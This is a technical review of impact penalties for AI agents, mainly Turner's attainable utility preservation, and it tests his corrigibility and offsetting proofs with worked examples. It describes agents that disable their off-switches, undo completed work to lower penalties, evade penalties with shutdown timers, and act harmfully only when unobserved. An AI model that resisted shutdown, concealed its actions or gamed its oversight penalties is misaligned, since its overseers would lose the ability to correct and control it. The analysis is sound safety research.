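# What can be proved about agents with limited impact: corrigibility, offsetting, clinginess and dynamic consistency

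## What is being proved, and about what kind of agent?

An impact penalty is a term in an artificial agent's goal that lowers the agent's score when its actions change the world a great deal. The idea comes from AI safety research. Nobody can yet write down everything that people care about, so a capable agent's goal will probably leave something out, and the agent may do great harm in pursuing it. Designers add the penalty in the hope that the agent will do only small harm even if its goal is faulty. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, see reason for optimism because low impact may be an easier target than the full range of human values.

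Designers want an impact penalty to keep an agent's effects small. They also want the agent to let people switch it off, to have no motive to undo its own work or restrain anyone else, and to keep stable preferences over time. Several researchers have tried to prove some of these properties, but their proofs are about mathematical objects, and the value of each proof depends heavily on how those objects are defined.

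### The agent

The agent in these proofs is a utility maximiser. It has a fixed goal, expressed as a utility function that assigns a number to every possible course of events, and a model that gives the probability of each observation after each action. It calculates the expected utility of every available plan and takes the first step of the best one.

One of the agent's actions is the null action, written ∅, which means doing nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives it the same effect as turning the agent off for one time step. Some impact penalties can be positive even when the agent does nothing, but the penalty that most of the theorems concern is always zero for the null action. Surprisingly many of the proofs need little more than this property.

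### The penalty and its baseline

Krakovna and colleagues split an impact penalty into two choices. One is the baseline, the situation that serves as the standard of comparison. The other is a measure of deviation, a number for how far the actual state lies from the baseline. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $d$ is the deviation of the new state $s_{t+1}$ from the baseline state $s'_{t+1}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of impact. The constant $\beta$ has to separate needless damage from necessary damage. With a suitable value, the penalty outweighs the few seconds that a robot saves by walking through a vase, but it does not outweigh the reward for an omelette, which nobody can make without breaking eggs.

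Naiff and Goel add a third ingredient, the agent's model of the world. Almost any action changes the distant future chaotically (their example is lifting a finger and thereby altering the weather), so a usable penalty can cover only the effects the agent can predict.

The following example illustrates the baseline. A robot works in a storeroom. At the start, a crate is on the floor and a chair is by the door. The robot lifts the crate onto a shelf and collects its reward. Meanwhile, a person carries the chair to the window, which she would have done regardless of what the robot did. The robot now considers its next action.

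| Baseline | The room used for comparison | What the robot pays for now |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Crate on the floor, chair by the door | The crate and the chair |
| Inaction (the robot never acted) | Crate on the floor, chair at the window | The crate, at every step while it stays on the shelf |
| Stepwise inaction (the robot skips only its present action) | Crate on the shelf, chair at the window | The effect of the next action only |

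Under the starting-state baseline, the robot gains by carrying the person's chair back to the door. Krakovna and colleagues tested for this in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where agents with that baseline took a dish off the conveyor belt before the customer could eat it. The inaction baseline removes this problem because the person also moves the chair in the comparison world. But it creates another, because the robot can lower its penalty by putting the crate back on the floor once it has its reward. In the corresponding simulation, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. With the inaction baseline and some penalty for the rescue, it rescued the vase and then put it back on the belt to break.

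The stepwise baseline penalizes the robot for moving the crate only once, when it lifts it. Putting the crate back would be a new action with its own penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, a 2025 paper on altruistic agents, adopts this baseline for the same reasons. The baseline avoids penalizing one action repeatedly, and it gives no penalty for not acting.

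The stepwise baseline can also miss delayed effects. If the robot sets a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. An inaction rollout fixes this by comparing the future in which the robot acts and then stays idle for many steps with the future in which it skips the action and stays idle for just as long. Inaction can still be dangerous, even though it gets zero penalty by mathematical convention. Naiff and Goel give the example of a self-driving car in a bend, which crashes if it does nothing.

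More recent work treats the baseline as an assumption in its own right. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares a person who takes advice from an AI system with the same person unaided, and acknowledges that this baseline changes over time because unaided skill fades with disuse. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) separates baselines that measure impact from reference values that measure how well an agent performs. The storeroom robot, for example, can match its impact baseline exactly and still perform badly if the storeroom burns down.

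### Attainable utility preservation

Alex Turner proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), the penalty that most of the theorems are about, in *Towards a New Impact Measure* (September 2018). Turner starts from the idea that impact is a change in someone's ability to achieve goals. An agent that makes one paperclip leaves nearly every other goal as reachable as before, unlike an agent that turns the planet into paperclips.

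Attainable utility measures this ability. Let $h$ be the history of actions and observations so far, let $a$ be the action under consideration, and let $\pi$ be a rule that picks each later action in the light of what the agent has observed by then. For a goal $u$ and a horizon of $m$ further steps, the attainable utility after $a$ is

$$Q_u(h,a)=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb E\bigl[\,u(x)\mid h,a,\pi\,\bigr],$$

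where $x$ is the stretch of events from $a$ to the end of the horizon, and the agent's model supplies the probabilities.

The attainable utility of $u$ is the score the agent would expect if it dropped its own goal and pursued $u$ from this point on as well as it could. Turner compares utility to the dollars a person has, and attainable utility to the dollars that person could earn within a year. Every goal takes values between 0 and 1, and a deactivated agent attains 0 on all of them.

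The raw penalty adds up the changes over a set $\mathcal U$ of auxiliary goals. Number the actions of a plan from 0, and let $I_k$ be the course of events in which the agent carries out the first $k$ of them and then idles until the plan would have ended. The charge for action $k$ is

$$P_k=\sum_{u\in\mathcal U}w_u\,\bigl|\,\mathbb E\,Q_u(I_k)-\mathbb E\,Q_u(I_{k+1})\,\bigr|,$$

where $Q_u(I_k)$ is the attainable utility at the end of $I_k$, and the agent takes both expectations from its position just before action $k$.

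The weight $w_u=2^{-\ell(u)}$ shrinks with the length $\ell(u)$ of a program that computes $u$, so simpler goals get more weight. In the full definition, $\mathcal U$ contains every computable goal; Turner's examples use a handful with equal weights. The two histories differ in one action. For the plan "open the door, cross the room, sit down", the penalty for opening the door compares opening it and then idling for two steps with idling for all three. The penalty for crossing the room is calculated with the door already open in both histories. AUP therefore uses a stepwise baseline with a rollout to the end of the plan. Turner also suggests calculating a second penalty right after the action and using the larger of the two, to catch effects that fade while the agent waits.

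Because this formula takes an absolute value, AUP penalises the agent for gains in ability as well as losses, which discourages it from gathering power. The abilities in the formula are the agent's own. Turner hopes to protect people's ability to reach their goals, but he uses the agent's ability as a proxy because it is simpler to define and, in his judgement, leads to better behaviour. None of the theorems proves that the proxy is a good one.

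(A small point of reading: taken literally, Turner's own notation averages over the observation after the action on the inaction side and holds it fixed on the other. In a random world that would give even the null action a small penalty. Turner states that inaction costs zero, so the formula above averages over that observation on both sides.)

A raw penalty of 0.15 means little without a scale. Turner's scale is a device that, on a signal, spends a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip. The penalty for sending that signal is the ImpactUnit, and the designer allows the agent $N$ such units. The impact budget is then $N\cdot\text{ImpactUnit}$, and the raw penalty divided by the budget is the scaled penalty. For a plan with actions 0 to $n$, the penalised utility is

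$$u'_A=u_A-\frac{P_0+P_1+\cdots+P_n}{B},$$

where $u_A$ is the agent's own goal and $B$ is the budget. The agent estimates the unit anew at each step and keeps the smallest non-zero value so far. If the current unit comes out as zero, every action except the null action receives a flat penalty of 1.01.

The sum above covers only the remaining steps of the plan, so an agent that presses a button, incurs a small penalty and gains nothing could keep pressing indefinitely, because the penalties for earlier presses no longer count. Turner's final utility function $u''_A$ therefore also subtracts the penalties already incurred, called PastImpacts, unless the rest of the plan consists entirely of null actions, in which case the agent scores the plan by $u_A$ alone. PastImpacts resets at the end of each epoch, a long fixed period for which Turner's example is a hundred years.

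Now the storeroom in numbers. Suppose lifting the crate brings an expected utility of 0.9 and doing nothing brings 0. There are two auxiliary goals with weight ½ each: reaching the door, and storing a lamp on the shelf. If the robot stays idle, it could attain 0.5 on the door goal and 0.9 on the lamp goal. If it lifts the crate, the way to the door is clearer and the shelf is fuller, and the figures become 0.7 and 0.8. The raw penalty is

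$$\tfrac12|0.5-0.7|+\tfrac12|0.9-0.8|=0.10+0.05=0.15.$$

Let the ImpactUnit be 0.05. With $N=4$, the budget is 0.20, the scaled penalty is 0.75, and lifting the crate scores $0.9-0.75=0.15$. This is above 0, so the robot lifts it. With $N=2$, the budget is 0.10, the scaled penalty is 1.5, and the score is $-0.6$, so the robot stays where it is.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, presents a later version of AUP for agents that learn from rewards. It proves that a standard learning algorithm (Q-learning) converges for this version, and reports cautious but effective behaviour even with randomly generated auxiliary goals. The formula that Naiff and Goel give for this version uses the total attainable value after inaction as the scale and omits the paperclip device. A proof about the 2018 definition does not automatically carry over, partly because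 a sum of rewards need not lie between 0 and 1.

### Scaled penalties above 1

The basic result about AUP agents follows from that bound between 0 and 1. Whatever its goal, the agent never chooses an action with a scaled penalty $c$ greater than 1. A plan that begins with such an action earns at most 1 from $u_A$ and loses at least $c$. Later actions cannot recover the loss, since each adds a penalty of zero or more, and past impacts only lower the score further. The plan is therefore worth at most $1-c$, which is below zero, while a plan of pure inaction is worth at least zero.

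The argument is sound and assumes only a bounded goal, a null action that is always available and carries no penalty, a non-zero ImpactUnit and an agent that really maximises. It explains why the figure of 1.01 above is just enough to stop the agent altogether. But the agent calculates the penalty from its own model, so the rule does not cover any effect that the model misses.

The rule also does not cover penalties of 1 or less. In one of Turner's examples, an agent can knock over a bucket of paint, which is its goal, or walk into a closet through a one-way door. There are four equally weighted auxiliary goals (paint spilt, paint not spilt, in the closet, out of the closet), and the budget is 0.5. Spilling the paint makes one of the four unattainable, for a raw penalty of ¼ and a scaled penalty of ½, and the agent spills it for a net score of ½. Entering the closet makes two unattainable,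 for a scaled penalty of exactly 1, so the rule does not exclude it. The agent stays out because entering gives it no reward.

### The properties

Turner understands corrigibility as an agent's propensity to accept correction and deactivation. The term has a longer definition in Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), *Corrigibility*, who list four requirements. A corrigible agent

1. tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
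2. does not manipulate or deceive them;
3. tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault;
4. preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it builds new systems or modifies itself.

A utility maximiser fails the first requirement by default. Suppose it expects utility 0.9 if it keeps running and 0 if someone switches it off, the chance of a switch-off is one half, and disabling the switch reduces its utility by 0.1. Its expected utility is 0.45 if it leaves the switch alone and 0.8 if it disables it. The agent would therefore disable the switch even without a fear of death, because it can serve its goal better while running.

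Soares and colleagues also state a smaller shutdown problem. They look for a utility function that makes the agent shut down when someone presses the button, gives it no reason to prevent or cause the press, lets it build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise leaves it to pursue its ordinary goal. They knew of no function that met all five conditions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) narrows the problem further. It sets aside deception, repair and preservation, limits the demand to specified circumstances, and drops the ban on causing shutdown, on the ground that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage shutdown. Off-switch corrigibility, the property in Turner's theorems, also concerns only shutdown, so proving it does not establish most of the properties on the 2015 list.

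In 2015, Soares and colleagues doubted that penalty terms would lead to a general understanding of corrigibility. They wanted an agent with no incentive to resist, and they compared adding a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. An impact penalty does leave the incentive in place. In the example above, a scaled penalty of 1.5 on disabling the switch lowers the value of that option from 0.8 to −0.7, so the agent leaves the switch alone. With a penalty of only 0.2, the option is worth 0.6, more than the 0.45 for leaving the switch alone, so the agent disables the switch. Anyone who shares the 2015 view will regard even a valid theorem about AUP as a theorem about how large a penalty is needed to outweigh the incentive.

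Offsetting means cancelling an effect to lower the penalty. It is *ex post* if the agent acts after causing the effect, as when the robot puts its crate back on the floor, and *ex ante* if the agent arranges the cancellation beforehand, for instance by building a machine that will return the crate on its own.

Clinginess, which some papers call interference, is a motive to stop other people or processes from changing the world. Scapegoating is avoiding the penalty by getting another agent to cause the effect. Penalties on effects on the world face a tradeoff between the two, because counting effects caused by other people gives the agent a reason to restrain those people, while exempting such effects gives it a reason to get other people to cause them.

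An agent is dynamically consistent if it expects its later self to rank plans as it ranks them now. Someone who resolves in the morning to go to bed early, but expects to prefer staying up by midnight, is dynamically inconsistent. A stronger definition also requires that the agent would not give anything up to restrict its own later options.

### Three grades of claim

Turner checked AUP against a list of desired properties, including these, and gave each a check mark. He explains that a check mark can mean anything from "probably true" to "provably true". That was a fair way to report early work, but it gives very different claims the same mark. Dynamic consistency got a check mark, with a proof for the case of a fixed ImpactUnit. "Plausibly efficient", meaning that someone could feasibly compute the penalty, also got one, although Turner writes under the same heading that he does not know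 how to make the computation tractable while keeping the other properties. In 2020 he withdrew his endorsement of this way of grading impact measures.

A theorem in the plain sense follows from the definitions together with assumptions that a designer could build in. The rule on scaled penalties above 1 is an example. Such theorems can still be weak. Turner's "no free attainable utility" theorem shows that an action which changes the agent's ability to achieve its own goal, compared with inaction, also changes its ability to achieve some other goal. This is true because halving every score in the agent's goal produces a different goal whose attainable utility changes whenever the original's does. But the theorem sets no lower limit on the size of the penalty, and it depends on an auxiliary set that contains every computable goal. With a short list of auxiliary goals, an action may help the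 agent without incurring a penalty.

Other theorems may have a correct one-line proof, but their practical value depends on whether their condition holds. For example, Turner proves that the agent leaves its off-switch alone whenever disabling the switch has a scaled penalty above 1. Whether real off-switches meet that condition is an empirical question, and Turner offers an expectation about it, not a proof.

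Informal arguments give reasons without a derivation, as in Turner's case that AUP agents have no reason to be clingy. His argument relies on intent verification, an extra rule against actions that do not help the agent's own goal. He writes that this rule "seems to" stop *ex ante* offsetting, and he ends the 2018 post by stating that he does not claim AUP is presently safe for artificial general intelligence.

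## Does an impact penalty keep an agent willing to be switched off?

Turner proves two results about shutdown in *Towards a New Impact Measure*. Both compare the null action ∅ with two other actions: $a_{\text{avoid}}$, which prevents anyone from disabling the agent, and $a_{\text{switch}}$, which shuts the agent off. Turner calls an agent off-switch corrigible if it prefers ∅ to both. Designers want an agent that lets people switch it off but doesn't switch itself off at the first opportunity.

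### An agent that already leaves the switch alone

Lemma 4 concerns agents that already have no incentive to interfere with their off-switch. If an agent that maximises $u_A$, without any penalty, prefers ∅ to both $a_{\text{avoid}}$ and $a_{\text{switch}}$, then so does the same agent with the penalty, which maximises $u''_A$. This is because the penalty is zero for ∅ and zero or more for the other two actions, so it cannot make either of them more attractive relative to ∅.

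The lemma is meant to show that an agent willing to be switched off remains willing when the penalty is added. The proof works if "∅" means doing nothing for the rest of the epoch. But Turner's agent ranks each first action by the best plan that begins with it, and a plan that begins with ∅ may continue with actions that incur a large penalty.

The following test is original to this report, not taken from Turner. A robot has to carry a box to the far end of a warehouse. A light beam across the corridor switches off any robot that passes through it. The robot can disable the beam and use the corridor, or wait for a worker to move away and then force a path through a stack of pallets.

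| Plan | Expected $u_A$ | Total scaled penalty | Penalised value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then go through the pallets | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Disable the beam, then use the corridor | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing at all | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the penalty, the robot waits, because 0.9 is more than 0.8. With the penalty, it disables its off-switch, because 0.7 is more than 0.4. The low penalty for disabling the beam is realistic, because disabling it now hardly changes what the robot could attain. An idle robot never crosses the beam and so stays on, and if it later needed the corridor for some auxiliary goal, it could disable the beam then.

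So the lemma does not cover this case. If ∅ means permanent inaction, the lemma is true, but its condition fails here because the unpenalised robot values doing nothing less than disabling the beam. If ∅ means the first step of a longer plan, the condition holds but the conclusion is false. The lemma is true under this second reading if we also assume that the unpenalised agent's best plan beginning with ∅ has a total penalty no larger than that of any plan beginning with $a_{\text{avoid}}$. A designer cannot tell from the agent's goal alone whether this assumption holds.

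### An agent that would gain by disabling the switch

Most utility maximisers do have something to gain from staying switched on, and Theorem 3 is about them. Turner calls it the anti-"survival incentive" incentive. Suppose $a_{\text{avoid}}$ is the best action by the agent's own goal, and let $U$ be the amount by which staying in operation beats inaction. The agent leaves the switch alone whenever

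$$U<\frac{P(a_{\text{avoid}})}{B},$$

where $P(a_{\text{avoid}})$ is the raw penalty for disabling the switch and $B$ is the impact budget. In particular, every agent leaves the switch alone if the right-hand side is greater than 1, because no goal can offer more than 1.

The proof compares the gain $U$ from disabling the switch, relative to inaction, with the scaled penalty $P(a_{\text{avoid}})/B$ for doing so. The agent refrains if the penalty is greater. This works only if $U$ is the gain before subtracting the penalty for disabling, but after subtracting any penalties for later actions. Turner describes $U$ as additional $u''_A$-utility, which could suggest that the disabling penalty has already been subtracted. On that reading, the theorem would subtract it twice. For instance, if the gain before the penalty is 0.8 and the scaled penalty is 0.5, $U$ would be 0.3. Since this is less than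 0.5, the theorem would imply that the agent refrains, even though it would be 0.3 better off disabling the switch.

Suppose survival is worth 0.3 to an agent and disabling the switch has a raw penalty of 0.5. With a budget of 1, disabling the switch is worth $0.3-0.5=-0.2$ compared with inaction, so the agent leaves it alone. With a budget of 2, disabling it is worth $0.3-0.5/2=0.05$, so the agent does it. The break-even budget is $0.5/0.3$, or about 1.67. The theorem doesn't specify the budget or the size of the penalty, so a designer can't use it alone to determine whether an actual agent would disable its switch.

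In this example, the general rule against scaled penalties above 1 excludes nothing once the budget reaches 1. Turner shows that the raw penalty for a single action never exceeds 1, so with a budget of at least 1, the scaled penalty cannot exceed 1 either.

To set the budget, Turner advises starting with a small $N$, the number of impact units the agent may use, and raising it slowly until the agent becomes useful. Suppose one unit is 0.25 in the example above. With $N=6$, the budget is 1.5 and disabling the switch is worth about −0.03. With $N=7$, the budget is 1.75 and disabling is worth about +0.01. A single increment changes how the agent behaves towards its switch, with no warning at $N=6$, and its designers may then be unable to lower $N$ again. Turner concedes that nobody knows which new plans an extra unit allows until they try it, and that people following the procedure are tempted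 to go one step too far.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tries to replace this guesswork. It points out that AUP keeps its penalty weight fixed for a given implementation, and instead adjusts the weight during operation using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques for tuning a threshold on observed errors. This gives guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes after finitely many observations. A low long-run rate is what a designer wants for many side effects, but it is less reassuring for an off-switch, because it still permits single failures, and one disabled switch could end the process that was supposed to correct the weight.

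### What determines the penalty for staying on

The best support for Theorem 3 is that AUP treats a deactivated agent as attaining 0 on every goal. In Turner's example, an agent stands in the leftmost of three squares. It has three equally weighted auxiliary goals, one for being in each square, and can attain 1 on all of them while it is running. A person may switch the agent off unless it disables the switch first. The budget is 0.5.

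Suppose the agent puts the chance of shutdown at 95%. In those 95% of cases, idling leaves it with 0 on each goal and disabling the switch leaves it with 1. The raw penalty for disabling is

$$\tfrac13\cdot0.95\,\bigl(|0-1|+|0-1|+|0-1|\bigr)=0.95,$$

and the scaled penalty is 1.9. The agent therefore lets the person switch it off. It also pays a scaled penalty of 0.1 if it shuts itself off, for the 5% of cases in which it would have stayed on. AUP penalises a departure from what would have happened anyway, in either direction.

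A lower chance of shutdown makes the penalty for disabling smaller, but it also makes disabling less worthwhile:

| Chance of shutdown if the agent idles | Most that disabling can gain | Scaled penalty for disabling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 1 | 2 |

The pattern is general in simple cases. Let $p$ be the chance of shutdown, $V$ the penalised utility that the agent can earn if it keeps running, and $A$ the weighted sum of the attainable utilities of a running agent. If disabling the switch has no other effect, the agent gains $pV$ by it and pays $pA/B$. The probability cancels, and the agent refrains exactly when

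$$B<\frac{A}{V}.$$

This formula follows from Turner's definitions, though it does not appear in the post. The designer can use it to choose a budget. Since $V$ cannot exceed 1, any budget below $A$ is small enough.

The method of avoiding shutdown also hardly matters. The agent might cut a wire, hide or lock the person out, but if it would then be running at the end instead of switched off, it is penalized for that difference. Dividing the job into small steps doesn't help either. If the agent unscrews the cover of the switch and then idles, the person can still switch it off, so the first step brings no penalty. The agent gets the full penalty when it cuts the wire.

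Turner notes that the theorem applies to anything that may disable the agent. This is awkward for a robot with a nearly empty battery, which will stop running if it idles. The penalty applies to a trip to the charging station just as it does to an attack on the off-switch, because both keep the robot running when inaction would not.

The agent also won't disable the switch if shutdown is certain, however large its budget. If it will be off by the end of the epoch whether or not it makes the reference paperclip, the long-term estimate of its impact unit is zero. This triggers the flat penalty of 1.01 on every action except ∅, including disabling the switch. The safeguard works only if the probability of shutdown is exactly 1. At 99.9%, the estimate is no longer zero, and whether the agent disables the switch depends on its budget again.

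### How far ahead the penalty must look

The calculation above compares a running agent with one that is switched off, so it works only if the comparison extends to the moment when shutdown would happen. If a person will press the button two steps from now but the penalty compares the two futures only one step ahead, the agent is still running in both.

The problem remains even if the auxiliary goals are defined over an unlimited future, because attainable utility assumes the best possible pursuit of each goal. After idling for one step, an agent pursuing such a goal would usually disable the switch, so its attainable utility is almost as high as if it had disabled the switch at once.

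Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give a small calculation. The only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step in which the agent is on. The agent shuts down permanently unless it chooses "disable" within the first two steps. A reward one step later counts $\gamma$ times as much, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. They give the attainable values at the first step as

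$$Q(\text{disable})=\frac{1}{1-\gamma},\qquad Q(\varnothing)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

The penalty for disabling is the difference, which is 1. A comparison with actual shutdown would have given $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.996$, the value in their experiments, that is 250. (The true difference looks smaller still. An agent that waits once and then disables the switch is never off, so on the reward as they define it the two values should be equal and the penalty should be zero.)

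This explains the trouble in the Survival Incentive gridworld, a small simulated room where the agent can't reach its goal unless it disables its off-switch within two turns. In Turner's 2018 experiments, an AUP agent that planned ahead with a simulator left the switch alone. The tabular version, which has no simulator and learns a value for each action in each state, failed because it could compare only one step of waiting. Turner and colleagues used the same test in 2019 under the name Correction, and their model-free agent failed it too.

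The remedy is an inaction rollout, in which the agent compares the two futures after enough idle steps that it is running in one and off in the other. In the 2019 experiments, the planning agent with the standard AUP penalty passed using nine-step rollouts. The length made no difference as long as the rollout covered the relevant events.

The model-free agent does leave the switch alone if the penalty weight $\lambda$ is greater than 1, but only because it no longer gains from reaching its goal. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary value to zero and makes the penalty exactly $\lambda$. The reward for success is then $1-\lambda$, which is negative. The agent therefore has no reason to disable the switch that stands in its way, and it would not finish its task in a room without a switch either.

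Turner's 2018 definition looks ahead to the end of the plan, so it avoids the one-step problem for any shutdown within the epoch. But an agent might still get round it by seizing control now and setting a timer to switch itself off just before the epoch ends. Both futures would then end with a deactivated agent, and the long-term penalty would be zero. Turner also calculates a second penalty immediately after the action. This penalty can be positive, because an agent with some other goal could cancel the timer and would benefit from being in control. But if that agent could equally well seize control one step later, the penalty reflects only a one-step head start. The theorem is not enough to determine whether that exceeds the budget.

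### What the agent compares itself with

AUP penalises gains in attainable utility as well as losses, and the clearest reason to do so is shutdown. If the agent expects to be switched off, disabling the switch raises its attainable utilities above what they would otherwise be. A penalty on losses alone would not count that gain. In *Conservative Agency*, the agent disabled its off-switch under a variant of AUP that counted only decreases, and also under relative reachability, an earlier penalty from Krakovna and colleagues.

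The baseline matters just as much. Suppose a running robot has total attainable utility 0.8, and a person is walking over to switch it off because it has spilt paint. If the robot had never acted, there would be no spill and nobody would want to switch it off.

| Baseline | Raw penalty for idling and letting the person switch it off | Raw penalty for disabling the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Current state: robot running | 0.8 | 0 |
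| Robot never acted: robot running | 0.8 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction: robot off | 0 | 0.8 |

For simplicity, the table counts only the effect of being on or off. If the agent compares the future with its current state, accepting shutdown counts as a large change and resisting it as none, so the penalty strengthens the survival incentive it was supposed to remove. Inaction can also be penalized, so the proofs of Lemma 4 and Theorem 3, which assume it isn't, no longer apply.

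The starting-state baseline has a similar weakness, since the agent is normally running when it starts. That variant failed Correction in 2019. Turner and colleagues attribute the failure to delayed effects, as with the model-free agent, since the comparison is with a state in which the agent can still reach the switch. The baseline of a world in which the agent never acted did pass, but in Correction the shutdown comes regardless of what the agent does, whereas in the paint example the person is responding to the robot's behaviour, which is the usual reason for wanting an off-switch.

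The stepwise baseline handles such surprises because the agent recalculates it from its current state. In another of Turner's examples, the agent thinks there is a 0.1% chance that anyone will switch it off, and then sees the person getting the switch ready. It now expects to be switched off if it idles, so the penalty for disabling the switch rises from almost nothing to about 1.9. The agent therefore stays where it is and does not try to force events back to its earlier forecast.

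### Turner's case for small budgets

Turner expects the scaled penalty for avoiding shutdown to be far greater than 1 in almost all cases, provided the budget is conservative. The original post introduced this claim with "There is reason to think", which Turner later changed to "I think". The argument is that being switched off takes away an agent's ability to achieve nearly everything, whereas the budget is a small multiple of the effect of making one paperclip.

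The formula $B<A/V$ makes this argument more precise. Suppose one paperclip has a raw penalty of 0.001, the running agent has total attainable utility $A=0.8$, and it could earn $V=0.9$. Then it leaves the switch alone for any $N$ up to 888, so a designer who allows ten or twenty paperclips' worth of impact has a large margin for error.

Turner's expectation is too strong as stated, though. When shutdown is unlikely, the scaled penalty is far below 1, as it was with the 0.1% chance, and the agent refrains only because it has equally little to gain. The margin of 888 also depends on invented numbers. Nobody has measured the penalty for a paperclip, or for disabling a switch, in a realistic setting. If the paperclip device had an unusually large effect, the budget would grow with it, which is why Turner suggests taking the smallest non-zero value from about fifty similar actions. The gridworld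 results support the argument in one respect: the planning agent in *Conservative Agency* left its switch alone with randomly generated auxiliary goals, so the effect did not depend on choosing goals that involved shutdown. But the gridworlds were tiny, and the agent had a perfect model of them.

A designer cannot just make the budget as small as possible. Turner points out that most actions change the chance of shutdown at least slightly, because people react to what the agent does. With $A=0.8$, an action that raises this chance by two percentage points has a raw penalty of 0.016. With a budget of 0.5, the scaled penalty is 0.032, which the action's usefulness can easily outweigh. With a budget of 0.01, it is 1.6, and the agent will never take the action, however useful it is. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) avoids relying on one number for both purposes by giving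 access to the off-switch its own utility term, separate from the AUP penalty.

Turner predicts "approval incentives" from the same sensitivity to people's reactions. If designers commit to switching the agent off when they see bad behaviour, then bad behaviour lowers its attainable utilities and incurs a penalty. Turner welcomes this as a limited awareness of human values, but the penalty depends on whether people find out. Suppose a harmful plan is worth 0.4 to the agent, with a budget of 0.5 and $A=0.8$. If people are likely to notice, and the chance of shutdown rises by one half, the scaled penalty is 0.8 and the agent rejects the plan. If the agent can carry out the plan unnoticed, that penalty disappears and the plan is worth up to 0.4. Turner acknowledges that the agent would do small bad things only when practically sure that nobody would find out, and lists concealment among the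 tactics that could defeat the penalty. Theorem 3 concerns how an agent responds to a person who has decided to press the button, and doesn't limit what the agent may do to keep that person from wanting to press it.

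## Can it be proved that the agent has no reason to undo what it has done?

An agent that has finished its task may still be able to reduce its penalty by undoing the result. In the conveyor-belt simulation by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent with an inaction baseline collected its reward for rescuing the vase and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

### The vase in numbers

Suppose the reward is 1 and the episode lasts eight steps. The vase is at the end of the belt, so it breaks at step 1 unless the agent lifts it off. If the agent puts it back at step 2, it breaks at that step. The penalty is 0.1 for each step at which the vase is whole in either the actual world or the comparison world but broken in the other.

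| What the agent does | Score with the inaction baseline | Score with the stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Lifts the vase and leaves it | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| Lifts the vase and puts it back | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |

With the inaction baseline, the vase in the comparison world is broken from step 1 onwards, so an agent that leaves the rescued vase alone is penalized at all eight steps. If the agent puts the vase back, the penalties stop after one step.

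With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty of 0.1 for lifting the vase, which would otherwise have broken. Idling afterwards adds no penalty, because the comparison world now contains the rescued vase too. Putting the vase back adds another 0.1. If the penalty covers effects up to the end of the episode, lifting the vase is penalized by 0.8 and putting it back by a further 0.7, so leaving it alone is still better than putting it back.

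A smaller penalty does not fix the inaction baseline. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, leaving the vase alone scores 0.92 and putting it back scores 0.99. This fits the simulations, in which Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty and kept whichever worked best. With the inaction baseline, five of the eight penalties they tested still made the agent put the vase back, and one gave mixed results. The other two avoided this only because they penalize just irreversible changes. A rescued vase can always go back on the belt and break, so the agent was not penalized for the rescue and had no reason to undo it. With the stepwise baseline, all eight penalties worked well.

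### Turner's lemma

*Towards a New Impact Measure* contains a general result about this, Lemma 2, which Turner calls the impossibility of *ex post* offsetting. Whatever the agent has done so far, no further action can lower the penalty it has already accumulated:

$$P_0+P_1+\cdots+P_n\ \le\ P_0+P_1+\cdots+P_n+P_{n+1}.$$

The proof is that each $P_k$ is a weighted sum of absolute values, so it is never negative, and adding another $P_k$ cannot reduce the total.

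This is correct, but it doesn't show that the agent has no reason to undo its work. Under the inaction baseline, the total penalty is also a sum of terms that are never negative. In the table, the agent has accumulated a penalty of 0.1 after step 1, and putting the vase back doesn't reduce that. The agent puts the vase back to avoid the 0.7 it would otherwise incur later. So the inequality in Lemma 2 holds even for an agent that undoes its work, which the lemma is supposed to rule out.

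The missing premise is that the null action has no penalty under AUP. Once the vase is off the belt, idling adds zero to the penalty and every other action adds zero or more, so the penalty can't make undoing the rescue more attractive than idling for the rest of the epoch. Turner states elsewhere in the post that plans consisting only of null actions have no penalty, so the stronger result follows from his definitions, although his proof of the lemma doesn't mention this premise.

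Turner's final utility function strengthens the result because it subtracts past penalties from every plan except pure inaction. Suppose the rescue had a scaled penalty of 0.3 and putting the vase back would add a penalty of 0.1. Putting it back is then 0.4 worse than pure inaction.

The lemma as Turner writes it also has a small gap. AUP measures each action's effect at the end of the plan, so a longer plan can change the penalty for an earlier action. For example, if a robot sweeps a floor and raises dust, the penalty might be 0.4 if the plan ends there, but 0.1 if the robot adds one null action and the dust settles before the measurement. The total falls although the robot did nothing more. The gap doesn't affect the agent's choices, because the agent ranks plans that all run to the end of the epoch. With a common end point, the penalty for an action doesn't depend on what the agent does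 afterwards, and the inequality holds.

The result still needs a null action that means doing nothing. A gridworld has one by design. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Krakovna said that doing nothing is "not so well defined" in the real world, and called this a possible obstacle to using such measures in realistic environments.

### What the lemma leaves open

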